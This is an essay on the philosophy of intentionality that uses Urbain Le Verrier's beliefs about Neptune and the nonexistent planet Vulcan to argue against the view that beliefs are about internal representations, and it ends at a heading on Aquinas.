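# Can Internal Representations Explain Intentionality?

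## Why would anyone say that we think about our own representations?

Intentionality is a mental state's feature of being of or about something. A belief can be about icebergs or the number 7, but neither icebergs nor the number 7 are about anything. These examples come from *Intentionality* (1987), an encyclopedia article by the philosophers of mind Dennett and Haugeland. Hopes, fears, memories and perceptions can also be about things. The word comes from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. Medieval philosophers used it as a technical term, and the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in 1874. Intentionality has no special connection with intending to act. An intention to finish an article is about something, but so is a belief about the weather, and Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) treats intentions as one kind of example among many.

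We can think about things that do not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and chemists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Because of such cases, many philosophers have supposed that we think about internal representations, which are states inside a thinker or machine that theorists take to stand for something. This is the representation-as-object view. The reasons for it go back to the fifth century BC and are better than they look. The view still sounds odd at first, because an astronomer who thinks about a planet seems to be thinking about the planet itself.

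### Object, content and vehicle

The object of a thought is what the thought is about, and its content is how the thought presents things as being. The content of a belief is what must be so for the belief to be true. When someone believes that Neptune is cold, the object is Neptune and the content is that Neptune is cold.

Object and content can vary separately. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but a person who does not know this may believe that Hesperus is shining while denying that Phosphorus is. Here there is one object and two contents. There can also be a content with no object. In Speaks's example, the name "Zeus" purports to be about someone, and so counts as a case of intentionality, although Zeus does not exist.

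The vehicle is the inner item, such as a pattern of neural activity or a stored symbol, that carries a content. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan describes it as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. A vehicle need not share any properties with the object it represents. For example, a warm neural pattern carries the belief that Neptune is cold.

Words on a page also have vehicles and contents, but they seem to get their aboutness from people. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about Napoleon use them to communicate. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing gets from the intentionality of something else. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right, and many philosophers think that beliefs have it while sentences, maps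 and fuel gauges do not. Pierre Jacob reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* that Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, because Dennett thinks our own intentionality is a product of natural selection.

### Three beliefs of Le Verrier

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier (1811–1877) held a true belief about a planet, a false belief about the same planet, and a belief about a planet that does not exist. He reached all three by much the same method, which makes him a useful test case.

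Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations they tried. The old observations might have been bad, a comet might have struck the planet, or it might have had a massive moon or been moving through a resisting medium. Newton's law of gravity might have failed at such distances, or an unseen planet might have been pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law, and by 31 August 1846 he had worked out where the unseen planet should be. On 18 September he wrote to ask Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, to look for it. The letter arrived on 23 September, and that night Galle and his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted place.

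So Le Verrier's belief that an unseen planet disturbs Uranus was true, though "unseen" is not strictly accurate, since Galileo and others had recorded Neptune without recognising it as a planet. Before the discovery, his belief was the general one that some planet or other was responsible, and one might hesitate to call it a belief about Neptune in particular. After 23 September, he could hold it about the planet that Galle had found. In either form, Neptune's pull on Uranus makes the belief true.

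Le Verrier's belief about Neptune's distance was false. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes the paper of 31 August, in which Le Verrier put the planet's mean distance from the Sun at 36.154 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun) and said the true value had to lie between 35.04 and 37.90. His letter to Galle, as printed in *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), gives the same figure. Neptune's real mean distance is 30.11 units, well below his lower limit. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), he also put the planet's mass at about 36 Earth masses, roughly twice the real value of 17.

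Le Verrier still found the planet because his errors partly cancelled. A heavier planet further away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one closer in. His average distance of 36 units over the whole orbit was wrong, but his orbit was also too elongated, which brought the planet in to 33.06 units at the start of 1847, much nearer to where Neptune really was.

Some of Le Verrier's contemporaries denied that he had been calculating Neptune's orbit. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician and astronomer at Harvard, said that Neptune was not the planet the analysis had predicted and called its discovery a "happy accident". In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that no one still identified the theoretical planet with the real one. Le Verrier answered that he had located Neptune through its effects on Uranus and had only slightly overestimated its distance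 and size. He seems to have had the better argument. The body pulling on Uranus was the one Galle saw, and Peirce later accepted that Neptune could account for the disturbance. If so, Le Verrier's belief about the distance was a mistaken belief about Neptune, not a belief about some other planet that didn't exist.

Vulcan, unlike Neptune, did not exist. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newtonian theory predicts. Le Verrier measured the excess at 38 seconds of arc per century. In September 1859 he suggested that it was caused by a planet inside Mercury's orbit or, since nobody had noticed one crossing the face of the Sun, by many smaller bodies. That December Edmond Lescarbault, a doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to him that he had watched a dark body cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier visited him, inspected his instruments,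 and presented the sighting to the Academy on 2 January 1860. The supposed planet came to be called Vulcan, and Le Verrier kept looking for it without success. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's excess motion by changing the law of gravity. When Le Verrier believed that Vulcan orbited the Sun, there was no planet for him to be right or wrong about, as there was when he was wrong about Neptune.

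### An inconsistent triad

What, then, was he thinking about? Victor Caston, a historian of ancient philosophy, traces the difficulty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality in Ancient Philosophy* to three claims. Each is plausible, and they cannot all be true:

1. Thinking is a direct relation to what one thinks about.
2. A relation holds only if everything it relates exists (or, for states of affairs, obtains).
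3. We sometimes think about what does not exist (or does not obtain).

Suppose that Le Verrier thinks about the planet Vulcan. Three claims then conflict: thinking is a direct relation to what one thinks about, a relation requires all its terms to exist (nobody can sit on a chair that is not there), and Vulcan does not exist. The first two imply that Vulcan exists. Rejecting any one of the claims leaves the other two compatible.

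The claim about relations and the claim that thinking is a relation together imply that one can think only of what is. Parmenides of Elea, who wrote early in the fifth century BC, seems to have accepted this principle. In his poem, a goddess tells the narrator that he can neither grasp nor express what is not. The Greek is ambiguous, and some scholars think she is worried about negative descriptions (what is not hot, what is not large) rather than nonexistence. Later Greek writers, however, took the puzzle to be about what does not exist and what is not the case. On that reading, Parmenides would have to say that Le Verrier never thought about Vulcan, despite searching for it for years.

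Parmenides held that if someone thinks of a thing, then the thing is, and he concluded that nobody can think of what is not. Protagoras, a sophist of the same century, used the same principle to argue that whatever someone thinks of must be. As Plato reports him in the *Theaetetus*, he held that nobody can believe what is not, so whatever a person experiences is true, and each human being is "the measure of all things". Vulcan would then have to be real, and there would have been no error in the figure of 36.

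Parmenides and Protagoras both preserve the relational picture of thought by denying that we ever think about what is not. As Caston observes, this requires either severely restricting what we can think about or counting too many things as existing.

Gorgias, another sophist, pointed out in his treatise *On Not Being* that anyone can think of a team of chariots racing over the sea, although no such team exists. It is therefore false that one can think only of what exists. The argument is hard to fault, but if the principle follows from two claims together, refuting it shows that at least one of them is false without showing which. Gorgias did not pursue that question. He went on to argue that, since some of our thoughts match reality and others do not, and we cannot tell them apart, we cannot know anything.

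### False belief and belief about nothing

"What is not" can mean a thing that does not exist or a state of affairs that does not obtain. Le Verrier's beliefs involved both, since Vulcan does not exist, while Neptune exists but does not have the mean distance of 36 units that he believed it had. A thought about a nonexistent thing can still be true, as when an astronomer today believes that Vulcan does not exist.

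Plato worked hard on the problem of falsehood, which his opponents used to argue that nobody can ever be wrong. They reasoned roughly that to believe falsely is to believe what is not, and what is not is nothing. Since believing nothing is not believing at all, they concluded that there are no false beliefs. In Plato's *Cratylus*, Cratylus also denies that anyone can speak falsely, concluding that someone who tries only makes a noise, like a person banging a pot.

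In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates considers the idea that false belief is taking one thing for another. This helps, because both things can be real. But it is hard to see how someone with both clearly in mind could make this mistake, since nobody tells himself that Socrates is Theaetetus. Socrates then compares memory to a block of wax in which perceptions leave traces. A person forms a false belief by matching a trace to the wrong new perception, like putting a foot in the wrong shoe. This would explain how someone could mistake a distant stranger for a friend, but not how anyone could believe that 5 and 7 make 11, since that mistake doesn't involve perception.

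The *Sophist* solves the problem of false belief by looking at the structure of statements. A statement, unlike a name, has one part that names a subject and another that says something about it. Belief has the same structure, since it is a kind of assertion that the soul makes silently to itself. Someone who believes falsely is therefore thinking about a real subject, not about nothing, and mistakenly takes it to be other than it is. Le Verrier's belief about the distance, for example, was about Neptune, and it attributed to Neptune a mean distance that a planet could have but Neptune does not.

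The account cannot be extended to Vulcan. It requires that one part of the statement name something, and "Vulcan" names nothing, so there is no subject for the rest of the statement to misdescribe. Caston adds that Plato offers no theory of naming, and that it is unclear what he could say about denials of existence, such as "there are no witches". The *Sophist* is still a good reply to the people who denied that falsehood was possible, but it does not address how a thought can be about something that never existed.

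### The attraction of inner objects

Anyone who agrees with Gorgias that we can think about what does not exist must reject some part of the relational picture. The earliest Stoics held that thought can relate us to nonexistent things. In 1911, Brentano suspected that thinking might be only "quasi-relational". Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, denies that treating a mental state as a representation presupposes any special relation between it and what it is about. Another strategy keeps the relation but says we are related to something else, which we can rely on to exist. Aristotle's inner images are an early candidate.

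Dennett and Haugeland give the simplest version of the argument, which they go on to reject. Poseidon does not exist, but an idea of Poseidon exists in each believer's mind, and one might say that this idea is the object of the belief. By the same reasoning, Le Verrier in 1859 was thinking about his representation of a planet, since there was no planet for him to think about.

This can mean two things. In Caston's description of the strategy, thought relates us to something *other* than what we think about. The representation mediates between us and the object of the thought, which may still be a planet. The representation-as-object view is bolder. It keeps the claim that thinking is a direct relation to what we think about, and adds that what we think about is always a representation. Taken strictly, it agrees with Parmenides that nobody ever thinks about what does not exist. But its account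 of people who seem to do so is much more charitable, because they are thinking about something that exists, though not where they take it to be.

The most obvious advantage of this view is that a person who has a thought always has whatever inner state carries it, even if the planet they are thinking about never existed or no longer does. If a relation can hold only between things that exist, thinking about a representation meets that requirement, and we don't have to posit nonexistent planets.

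The view also explains how thoughts about things that don't exist can differ. In 1848 Babinet proposed a planet beyond Neptune and named it Hyperion. Neither his Hyperion nor Le Verrier's Vulcan exists, so we can't distinguish the two astronomers' thoughts by the objects they were about. Yet the thoughts were different, since one would have sent an observer to look at the outer edge of the solar system and the other near the Sun. The astronomers' representations did differ. Representations could also explain what people did, because something in Le Verrier, rather than Vulcan itself, caused telescopes to be pointed, and a representation, as a state inside the thinker, is in the right place to guide action.

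Another reason is that a thinker may have no perception of the object to go on. Le Verrier found Neptune by calculation, without looking at the sky. François Arago, who had set him to work on Uranus, told the Academy that Le Verrier had seen the new body at the end of his pen. In the summer of 1846, Le Verrier could not have picked the planet out from the stars around it. It is tempting to say that he was thinking about his own conception of a planet with a certain mass and orbit. He could inspect and revise that conception at his desk, whether or not any real planet matched it.

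Perhaps the strongest reason is that true and false beliefs can seem so alike to the person who holds them. Philosophers of perception have a well-known argument of this kind, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates with an oasis and a mirage. A traveller who sees an oasis may have an experience that seems identical to the one a mirage would produce. With the mirage, there is no water to see, though the traveller seems to be aware of something. Some philosophers infer that this something is a "sense datum", an item produced at least partly by the mind. Since the oasis looks the same, they conclude that the traveller is immediately aware of a sense datum there too, and of the water only through it.

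The argument carries over to belief quite easily. In 1846 and again in 1859, Le Verrier began with a small discrepancy in a planet's motion, trusted Newton, and inferred an unseen mass. He could not have told from his reasoning alone that he would be right once and wrong once. If he was thinking about a representation in 1859, and his state of mind in 1846 was of the same kind, it is natural to say that he was thinking about a representation then too. One may well doubt the step from "he could not have told the difference" to "there was no difference in what he was thinking about". But if one accepts it, the view applies to every belief, and Le Verrier was thinking about a representation even when he correctly concluded that a planet was disturbing Uranus.

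## Can an internal representation be the object of a belief?

If Le Verrier was thinking about a representation even when he was right, then his true belief about Neptune was about something in his own head. More generally, if representations were the objects of thought, true beliefs would be about representations and not the world. But true beliefs are about the world, so representations are not the objects of thought. We can call this the veridical-belief objection to the representation-as-object view, since a veridical belief is one that is true of what it is about.

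In this form, the objection is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds the view. They already accept that true beliefs are about representations, and a flat denial gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection is much stronger when it appeals to the connection between what a belief is about and what makes it true.

### The premises

"Idea" is the traditional word for an internal representation. Using it, we can set out the argument like this:

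1. If the representation-as-object view is right, every belief is about one of the believer's ideas.
2. A belief that attributes a property to what it is about is true only if what it is about has that property.
3. In October 1846, Le Verrier had a true belief which attributed to its object the property of being a planet beyond Uranus.
4. None of Le Verrier's ideas was a planet beyond Uranus.

Therefore, the representation-as-object view is false.

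If the view is right, Le Verrier's belief that Neptune was a planet beyond Uranus was about one of his ideas, presumably his idea of Neptune, and it was true only if that idea was a planet beyond Uranus. The idea was not a planet, so the view implies that the belief was not true, but it was. (It helps to consider his belief after Galle's observation, because before then he may have believed only that some planet or other lay beyond Uranus.) The argument is valid, so a defender of the view has to reject a premise.

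The proposal that only false or empty beliefs are about ideas has difficulties of its own, and the arguments for taking beliefs to be about ideas also cover beliefs about real things. They begin with a thought about Vulcan and extend the result to Neptune, on the ground that Le Verrier's state of mind was of the same kind both times. Anscombe gives another reason for treating the cases alike in a 1965 paper included in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). She argues that whether a thing exists cannot make much difference to how we analyse a sentence of the form "X thought of ...". So if we bring in an idea when someone thinks of Zeus, we should bring one in when someone thinks of Winston Churchill. Yet a person who thinks of Churchill is surely thinking of him and not of an idea. Anscombe adds that this fact prompted the inquiry. We were looking for something to play the part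 for Zeus that Churchill himself plays when someone thinks of him, and it would be odd to conclude that Churchill never played it.

The demand for equal treatment can therefore also be used against the view. If Le Verrier's thoughts of 1846 and 1859 must have had the same kind of object, and his 1846 thought was not about an idea, then his 1859 thought was not about an idea either.

The premise about truth is close to a platitude. Jacob gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a socialist. Her belief is true if and only if a particular man is a socialist, and we could not find out whether he is by examining Ava's mind. She can have the belief without ever having seen him. Inner objects were attractive partly because Le Verrier had never seen the planet he was calculating. Ava's case suggests that a belief about a man or a planet does not become a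 belief about an idea just because the believer has never perceived its object.

The reasoning needed to deny that Le Verrier's belief was true would also make nearly every belief about anything outside the mind false, including the belief that Paris is in France. The view was meant to explain how people can think about Vulcan, and it would be strange if it ruled out true beliefs about Neptune.

The remaining premise is that no idea is a planet. *On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) offers a useful comparison. Quine notes that the Parthenon is physical and visible while the Parthenon-idea is mental and invisible, and remarks that it is hard to imagine two things less alike. Neptune and the Neptune-idea differ in the same way. If ideas are states of the brain, Le Verrier's Neptune-idea was inside his skull and weighed no more than his brain. If ideas are immaterial, his Neptune-idea had no location,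 so it could not have been beyond anything.

### Recalculating Le Verrier's beliefs

Suppose that Le Verrier's ideas were states of his brain. They were then always about one astronomical unit from the Sun, because he was on the Earth. He estimated Neptune's mean distance from the Sun at 36.154 units, which was about 6 units too high. But if his belief was about his idea of Neptune, the estimate was about 35 units too high, and even the correct figure, 30.11, would have been about 29 units too high. He would have been right only if he believed that Neptune was about one unit from the Sun, the same distance as the Earth.

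Other beliefs fare no better:

| Belief | Ordinary verdict | Verdict if the belief is about the believer's idea |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune lies beyond Uranus | True | False: the idea is on the Earth |
| Neptune's mean distance is 36.154 units | False | False, but by a different margin |
| Neptune is smaller than the Moon | False | True: the idea fits inside a head |
| Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's orbit | False | False: the idea travels with the Earth |
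| Vulcan exists | False | True: the idea exists |
| Vulcan does not exist | True | False: the idea exists |

Some of these verdicts agree with the ordinary ones, but only by coincidence. On this view, Le Verrier's belief that Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's orbit is false because the representation it is about was in his head, and it would have been false even if astronomers had found the planet.

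The view does badly with Vulcan, even though it was designed for such cases. On this view, Le Verrier's belief that Vulcan existed was true, because his idea of Vulcan existed. It also implies that astronomers who stopped believing in Vulcan after 1915 gave up a true belief for a false one, and that general relativity had no bearing on which belief was true. Existence may not be a property in the way that being a planet is, but the view still has to explain what makes a belief in something's existence true, and the obvious answer is that the thing the belief is about exists.

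The same problem arises for every denial of existence. To deny that Vulcan exists, a person must have an idea of Vulcan, and the existence of that idea makes the denial false. So no denial of existence could be true. Brentano saw in 1911 that this cannot be right. In a passage that Jacob quotes, he observes that a correct denial rules out the existence of the object denied.

Quine makes the point with an imaginary philosopher called McX, who thinks that Pegasus must exist in some way, because otherwise nobody could meaningfully deny that he does. McX doesn't believe in a flesh-and-blood winged horse, so when pressed, he says that Pegasus is an idea in people's minds. Quine grants for the sake of argument that there is a Pegasus-idea, and even that there is only one, though he finds this implausible. But people who deny that Pegasus exists are not talking about that idea. McX would never confuse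 the Parthenon with the Parthenon-idea, and he makes the mistake with Pegasus only because he would rather accept an obvious counterfeit than admit that there is no Pegasus.

Quine thinks that McX has confused meaning with naming. "Pegasus" has a meaning, and McX assumes that a word can have a meaning only if it names something. He then takes the meaning to be the thing named. Since it is fairly plausible that meanings are ideas in the mind, he concludes that Pegasus is an idea. But a name's meaning is different from the thing it names, even when that thing is real. "Evening Star" and "Morning Star" both name Venus, but if they had the same meaning, people could have discovered that they name one planet by reflecting on the words, without looking at the sky.

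Quine also uses Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions to show how we can deny that something exists without presupposing that it does. We replace the name with a description, such as "the planet inside Mercury's orbit that causes Mercury's excess motion". "Vulcan does not exist" then becomes "either nothing is such a planet or more than one thing is". The new sentence is true, and no part of it purports to name Vulcan. This does not fully explain thoughts about nonexistent things, but we do not need an idea of Vulcan to be the thing whose existence we deny.

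### Looking for things and admiring people

We can also find out what someone is thinking about by looking at what they do, which can seem less technical than using truth conditions. The philosopher Gilbert Harman uses the story of Ponce de León, the Spanish explorer who is supposed to have searched Florida for the Fountain of Youth. Crane (2001) reports in *Intentional objects* that Harman, though he does not claim to have a full theory of what such searches are for, insists that any acceptable theory must count Ponce de León as looking for something, without implying that this thing was mental.

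Harman seems to be right. Ponce de León had an idea of the fountain before he reached Florida. If he was looking for that idea, he already had it and didn't need the expedition. Brentano similarly said that a man who promises to marry a woman does not promise to marry his own idea of a woman. Le Verrier's behaviour would be just as hard to understand, because he would have had no reason to visit Lescarbault and search for years for an idea he already had.

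Anscombe distinguishes two uses of the word "object". In the older use, an object is always the object *of* something, such as a desire or a thought. In the modern use, it is simply a thing, like the objects that the police find in a suspect's pockets. Le Verrier's search for a planet that did not exist had an object in the older sense, since the question of what he was looking for has a correct answer. It does not follow that the search had an object in the modern sense, so we do not have to find an existing thing that it was about. Anscombe traces to a confusion of these two uses the sort of argument that concludes that, because no planet was there, what Le Verrier was looking for must have been in his mind.

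Examples about real people avoid the confusion that a nonexistent object can cause. Crane quotes John Searle's example of Bill, who admires President Carter. Searle says that Bill admires the man himself and not "some shadowy intermediate entity". Crane thinks other parts of Searle's account are wrong, but he agrees with this one. Bill does not admire Carter by first admiring something else. Perhaps he admires Carter for brokering the Camp David Accords. Bill's idea of Carter did not broker them, and if Bill admired that idea, he would be admiring a part of himself.

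Anscombe says the same about worship. The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus, not an idea, even though the idea existed and Zeus did not.

### Two astronomers and one planet

In 1848 Le Verrier and his critics argued about whether Neptune was the planet he had predicted. To simplify, suppose he tells a colleague that Neptune's mean distance from the Sun is about 36 astronomical units, and the colleague replies that it is about 30. They seem to disagree, and at most one of them can be right.

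But if Le Verrier and his colleague are each thinking about their own idea, they are not disagreeing. Two people contradict each other only if one affirms and the other denies the same claim about the same thing. If I believe that my tea is hot and you believe that yours is not, we can both be right. Similarly, Le Verrier would be attributing one distance to his idea, and his colleague would be attributing another distance to a different idea. They could not agree about Neptune either, because they would not be thinking about the same thing.

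On this view, the objects of thought are states inside a thinker, and a state of Le Verrier's brain is not a state of anyone else's. A defender might reply that the astronomers share an idea, and perhaps they do, in the sense that two people can think the same thing. But if that idea is something abstract that both brains somehow express, it is not an internal representation. It is not a planet either, so the objection about truth still applies.

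The defender might instead say that the astronomers disagree about whose idea is more accurate. This sounds like a disagreement, but an idea has to be accurate about something. If that thing is Neptune, the astronomers can dispute the accuracy of their ideas only by thinking about Neptune.

In the dispute of 1848, Babinet maintained that the theoretical planet was not Neptune. If the theoretical planet was Le Verrier's idea, Babinet was trivially right, because no idea is a planet. He would have been right even if Galle had found a planet with exactly the predicted mass and orbit. Le Verrier answered that he had located Neptune but overestimated its distance and size. That answer makes sense only if his earlier calculations were already about the planet Galle later saw.

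A related problem arises within a single mind. Le Verrier could think about both Neptune and his own idea of Neptune. He might have believed that his idea of the planet had changed a great deal since August 1846, without believing that the planet had changed at all. Jacob notes that many beliefs are about mental states and many are not, and that on a medieval way of thinking the concept of a dog is true of animals, while the concept of *being a concept* is true of something in the mind. The representation-as-object view has trouble distinguishing such beliefs. If the belief that Neptune has changed is about the Neptune-idea, it attributes the same property to the same object as the belief that the Neptune-idea has changed. The two beliefs would then be true in exactly the same circumstances, which they plainly are not.

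One could try to separate them by saying that the belief about the Neptune-idea is about an idea of the Neptune-idea. But then whenever Le Verrier tries to think about his Neptune-idea, he thinks about his idea of it instead. If he tries to think about that second idea, he thinks about a third.

### Perhaps the idea only encodes a planet

A defender could reply that an idea can encode a planet's properties without having them, just as a star catalogue encodes positions in the sky without occupying them. On this account, our belief that Neptune lies beyond Uranus is about our idea of Neptune, and it is true because that idea encodes the property of lying beyond Uranus. The belief does not attribute that location to the idea itself.

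This gives the correct result for that belief. But Le Verrier's idea of Neptune also encoded a mean distance of 36.154 astronomical units and a mass of about 36 Earths, both of which were too high. If encoding a property is enough for truth, his beliefs about those were true too. A person's idea of a planet encodes whatever the person takes the planet to be like, so every sincere belief would be true. Protagoras reached that conclusion, and the view that representations are the objects of belief was meant to avoid it.

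The defender therefore needs to add that something in the world has the encoded properties. If a single thing must have all of them, Le Verrier's idea would fit nothing, because no planet with the other properties in his idea has a mean distance of 36.154 units. Even his belief that Neptune lies beyond Uranus would then be false.

A looser requirement is that the idea fit one thing better than it fits anything else. This is the wrong test, though Neptune may pass it. A badly misinformed astronomer might have an idea of Neptune that fitted some other planet better. We would want to say that he was wrong about Neptune, but by this test he would be largely right about a planet he had never heard of. Plato had a similar worry. As Caston explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates asks in the *Theaetetus* how a thought made up of general characteristics, which other people share,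 could be about Theaetetus and not Theodorus.

Locke and Hume held that ideas are images of their objects, so one might appeal to resemblance instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard difficulty to William of Ockham and illustrates it with an example from Wittgenstein. A picture of a man walking up a hill looks just as much like a man walking backwards down it, but a thought that he is walking up is not also a thought that he is walking backwards down. Resemblance therefore doesn't determine which of the two the thought represents.

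The defender would surely like to say that the belief is true if *Neptune* is the way the idea encodes, because the idea is about Neptune. This gives the right result for every belief about Neptune in the table. But it assumes that the idea is about Neptune, and we wanted to know how an inner state can be about a planet. It also makes the belief's truth depend on the planet, so it is hard to see why we should still say that the belief is about the idea.

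To say that a state of Le Verrier's brain encoded a planet's distance is already to say that it represented something as being at that distance, though the word "encodes" partly conceals this. The figure 36.154 on a sheet of paper could encode a distance, a price or a temperature, depending on how people use the sheet. Crane makes the general point that what a representation is about is part of what makes it that representation. If so, we cannot first identify the Neptune-idea and then use it to explain how anyone can think about Neptune.

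The defender can also apply this approach to existence. "Vulcan does not exist" would mean that nothing in the world corresponds to the Vulcan-idea, which is true. This removes the absurd result that all such denials are false. But "nothing corresponds to the idea" has to mean that there is no planet of the kind the idea represents, so it too relies on what the idea represents. And Quine's paraphrase gives us a true denial without mentioning an idea.

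### Perhaps we reach the planet through the idea

Another defence is to give up the claim that ideas are the only things we think about. On this view, Le Verrier did think about Neptune, but indirectly, by thinking about his idea of it. The idea is the immediate object of the belief and the planet is the remote one. The planet can then make the belief true, and two astronomers can disagree about the planet through their different ideas of it.

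We do sometimes think about one thing by way of another. Before anyone had knowingly seen Neptune, Le Verrier thought about whatever was causing the irregularities in Uranus's motion by thinking about the irregularities. But he had to connect the two, since someone who noticed the irregularities and never wondered about their cause would not have been thinking about a planet, even indirectly. Le Verrier could make the connection only because he could think about an unseen planet as well as about Uranus.

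If thinking about an idea works in the same way, Le Verrier has to take his Neptune-idea to be an idea of a planet, and taking it that way is itself a thought about a planet. According to the defence, he can have such a thought only by thinking about an idea, which he again has to take to be an idea of a planet. That requires another thought about a planet, and so on without end. So thinking about an idea lets him think about the planet only if he could already do so.

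The defender can stop this regress by saying that Le Verrier's idea is simply about Neptune, so that he automatically counts as thinking about Neptune when he thinks about the idea. But thinking about a representation is not generally a way of thinking about what it represents. A restorer can wonder whether the varnish on a portrait of Napoleon is cracking without thinking about Napoleon. Similarly, a neurologist with a good enough scanner could have studied the brain state that was Le Verrier's idea of Neptune without having heard of Neptune.

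Le Verrier seems to need only to have the idea of Neptune, not to think about that idea. The restorer and the neurologist show that one can think about a representation without thinking about what it represents. Conversely, if having an idea about Neptune is enough for thinking about Neptune, Le Verrier does not need a further thought about the idea, and calling the idea the immediate object of his belief explains nothing further. On this defence, an idea can also be about a planet without being so by way of a thought about something else. There is then no obvious reason why a belief cannot be about a planet in the same way.

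The defence does not help with Vulcan either, because the original puzzle also applies to the idea of Vulcan. If thinking about Vulcan could not be a relation to Vulcan, since there was no such planet, then the idea cannot be about Vulcan by being related to it. Crane concludes more generally that if we can represent what does not exist, representing is not a relation between a representation and a thing. The defender will have to give up one of the three conflicting claims for ideas, and could have given up the same claim for thoughts from the start.

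Anscombe uses grammar to parody talk about immediate and indirect objects. In the sentence "John sent Mary a book", the direct object is a book. Nobody would claim that someone who says this is immediately saying that John sent a *direct object*, and only indirectly that he sent a book. Anscombe thinks that many persuasive views about ideas contain the same nonsense in a less visible form. The parody alone would not convince me that the defence is nonsense, because people do come to think about some things by way of others, as Le Verrier came to think about Neptune by way of Uranus. But in those cases we can say what the intermediate thing is and how the thinker gets beyond it. Nobody seems able to explain how a thinker gets from an idea to the planet without presupposing a thought about the planet.

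### Does any version escape?

Distinguishing two senses of "about" may be worthwhile, but it does not rescue the view, because neither sense makes a representation the object of Le Verrier's belief about Vulcan. Georgalis, a philosopher who defends and extends Searle's theory, argues that the question of what a mental state is about has both a subjective and an objective reading. We might then say that Le Verrier's belief was objectively about nothing but subjectively about something. If the subjective object is whatever Le Verrier took himself to be thinking about, it is a planet near the Sun. He did not take himself to be thinking about his own idea.

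An idealist can reject the premise that no idea is a planet. On Berkeley's view, physical things are collections of ideas, so Neptune is made of ideas. This is a consistent reply to the argument as I have stated it, and refuting it would take a good deal of metaphysics, but it does little to support the representation-as-object view. An idealist still has to distinguish Neptune from Vulcan, and can't do that by identifying each planet with Le Verrier's idea of it, since he had both ideas. Neptune has to be a much larger and more orderly collection, which includes what Galle saw and what other observers would see. Le Verrier's belief was then about that collection, not about the representation in his mind when he wrote to Berlin.

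A more modest version of the view avoids the objection most easily. It holds that a representation mediates between us and what we think about, but is not itself what we think about. If Le Verrier's belief was about Neptune and he had it by having a Neptune-idea, the planet's position still made it true, and his colleague could still contradict him. But this version gives up the claim that the representation is the object of the belief. We also still need to explain what makes the idea an idea of Neptune.

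Some beliefs are about representations. Le Verrier could think about his own idea of Neptune, and a psychologist could investigate it. Anscombe allows for this when she protests, against Locke, that the mind is employed about things and not about ideas, unless we are thinking about ideas. The objection applies only to the claim that we are always thinking about ideas. If a belief attributes vagueness to an idea, and the idea is vague, the belief is true in the ordinary way.

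### Representations without the inner objects

The argument leaves open whether there are internal representations. It needed only the premise that none of Le Verrier's ideas was a planet, which someone who believes in ideas can also accept. Quine was willing to grant that there is a Pegasus-idea, but denied that people are talking about it when they say that Pegasus does not exist. Anscombe says that having an idea of Zeus may be what gives "X worshipped Zeus" a chance of being true, even though the idea is not what X worshipped. She is less sure that having an idea of something helps explain thinking of it, since "thinking of" and "having an idea of" are so similar that one does little to explain the other.

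Several of the considerations that made inner objects attractive also remain reasons to believe that we have representations, though not that our thoughts are about them. Babinet's thoughts about Hyperion differed from Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan, and a difference between their representations might explain this. The representations could give the thoughts different contents, as with "Evening Star" and "Morning Star", without being what either man was thinking about. Likewise, a state of Le Verrier's brain could have caused him to write to Galle whether or not he ever thought about that state.

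The letter itself is a reasonable model of an internal representation. Without it, Galle would probably not have searched that part of the sky on 23 September. He read it to learn where to look for a planet, and then he looked there. Le Verrier may have had something in his head that guided him in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because the letter was about Neptune only because of the people who wrote and read it, and there was nobody inside Le Verrier to read his ideas.

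## Where did the objection come from?

The question of whether we think about an inner item or only think with it goes back at least to Aristotle, who raised it about memory. In *On Memory and Recollection*, he supposes that perceiving a thing leaves a trace in the body, much as a signet ring leaves a mark in wax. When we remember an absent friend, the trace is present but the friend is not, so Aristotle asks which of them we remember. If we remember the trace, we never remember anything absent, but if we remember the friend, it is hard to see how, since only the trace is there to affect us. The first of these problems resembles the veridical-belief objection, with memory in place of belief.

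Aristotle answers by comparing the trace to a painting of an animal, which we can look at either as a painted figure or as a likeness of an animal. Similarly, we can attend to a trace in its own right or treat it as being of something else, and we remember the friend only when we treat the trace as being of him.

Aristotle's word for such traces is *phantasmata*, usually translated as "images". The translation is slightly misleading because, as Caston explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have content even when a person isn't visualising anything. Aristotle used them to solve problems he thought his predecessors had failed to solve. Some had held that thought reaches out to its object like a ray, but we think in the same way about things that do not exist, which a ray could not reach. Platonists took thoughts to be of Forms, which always exist, but we can also think of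 Socrates, who was dead, and the hippocentaur, which never lived, and neither has a Form. On Aristotle's account, a change in the thinker's body can represent Socrates or a hippocentaur whether or not either exists.

He does not seem to have treated this bodily change as what the thought is about. He compares thinking to doing geometry with a diagram. A geometer has to draw a triangle of some particular size, but he ignores the size and uses the drawing to think about triangles in general. The comparison with a painting is less clear, since it suggests that someone who remembers is looking at something inside himself. A reader who took it literally could conclude that we know absent things by inspecting inner pictures.

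### Aquinas on science and honey

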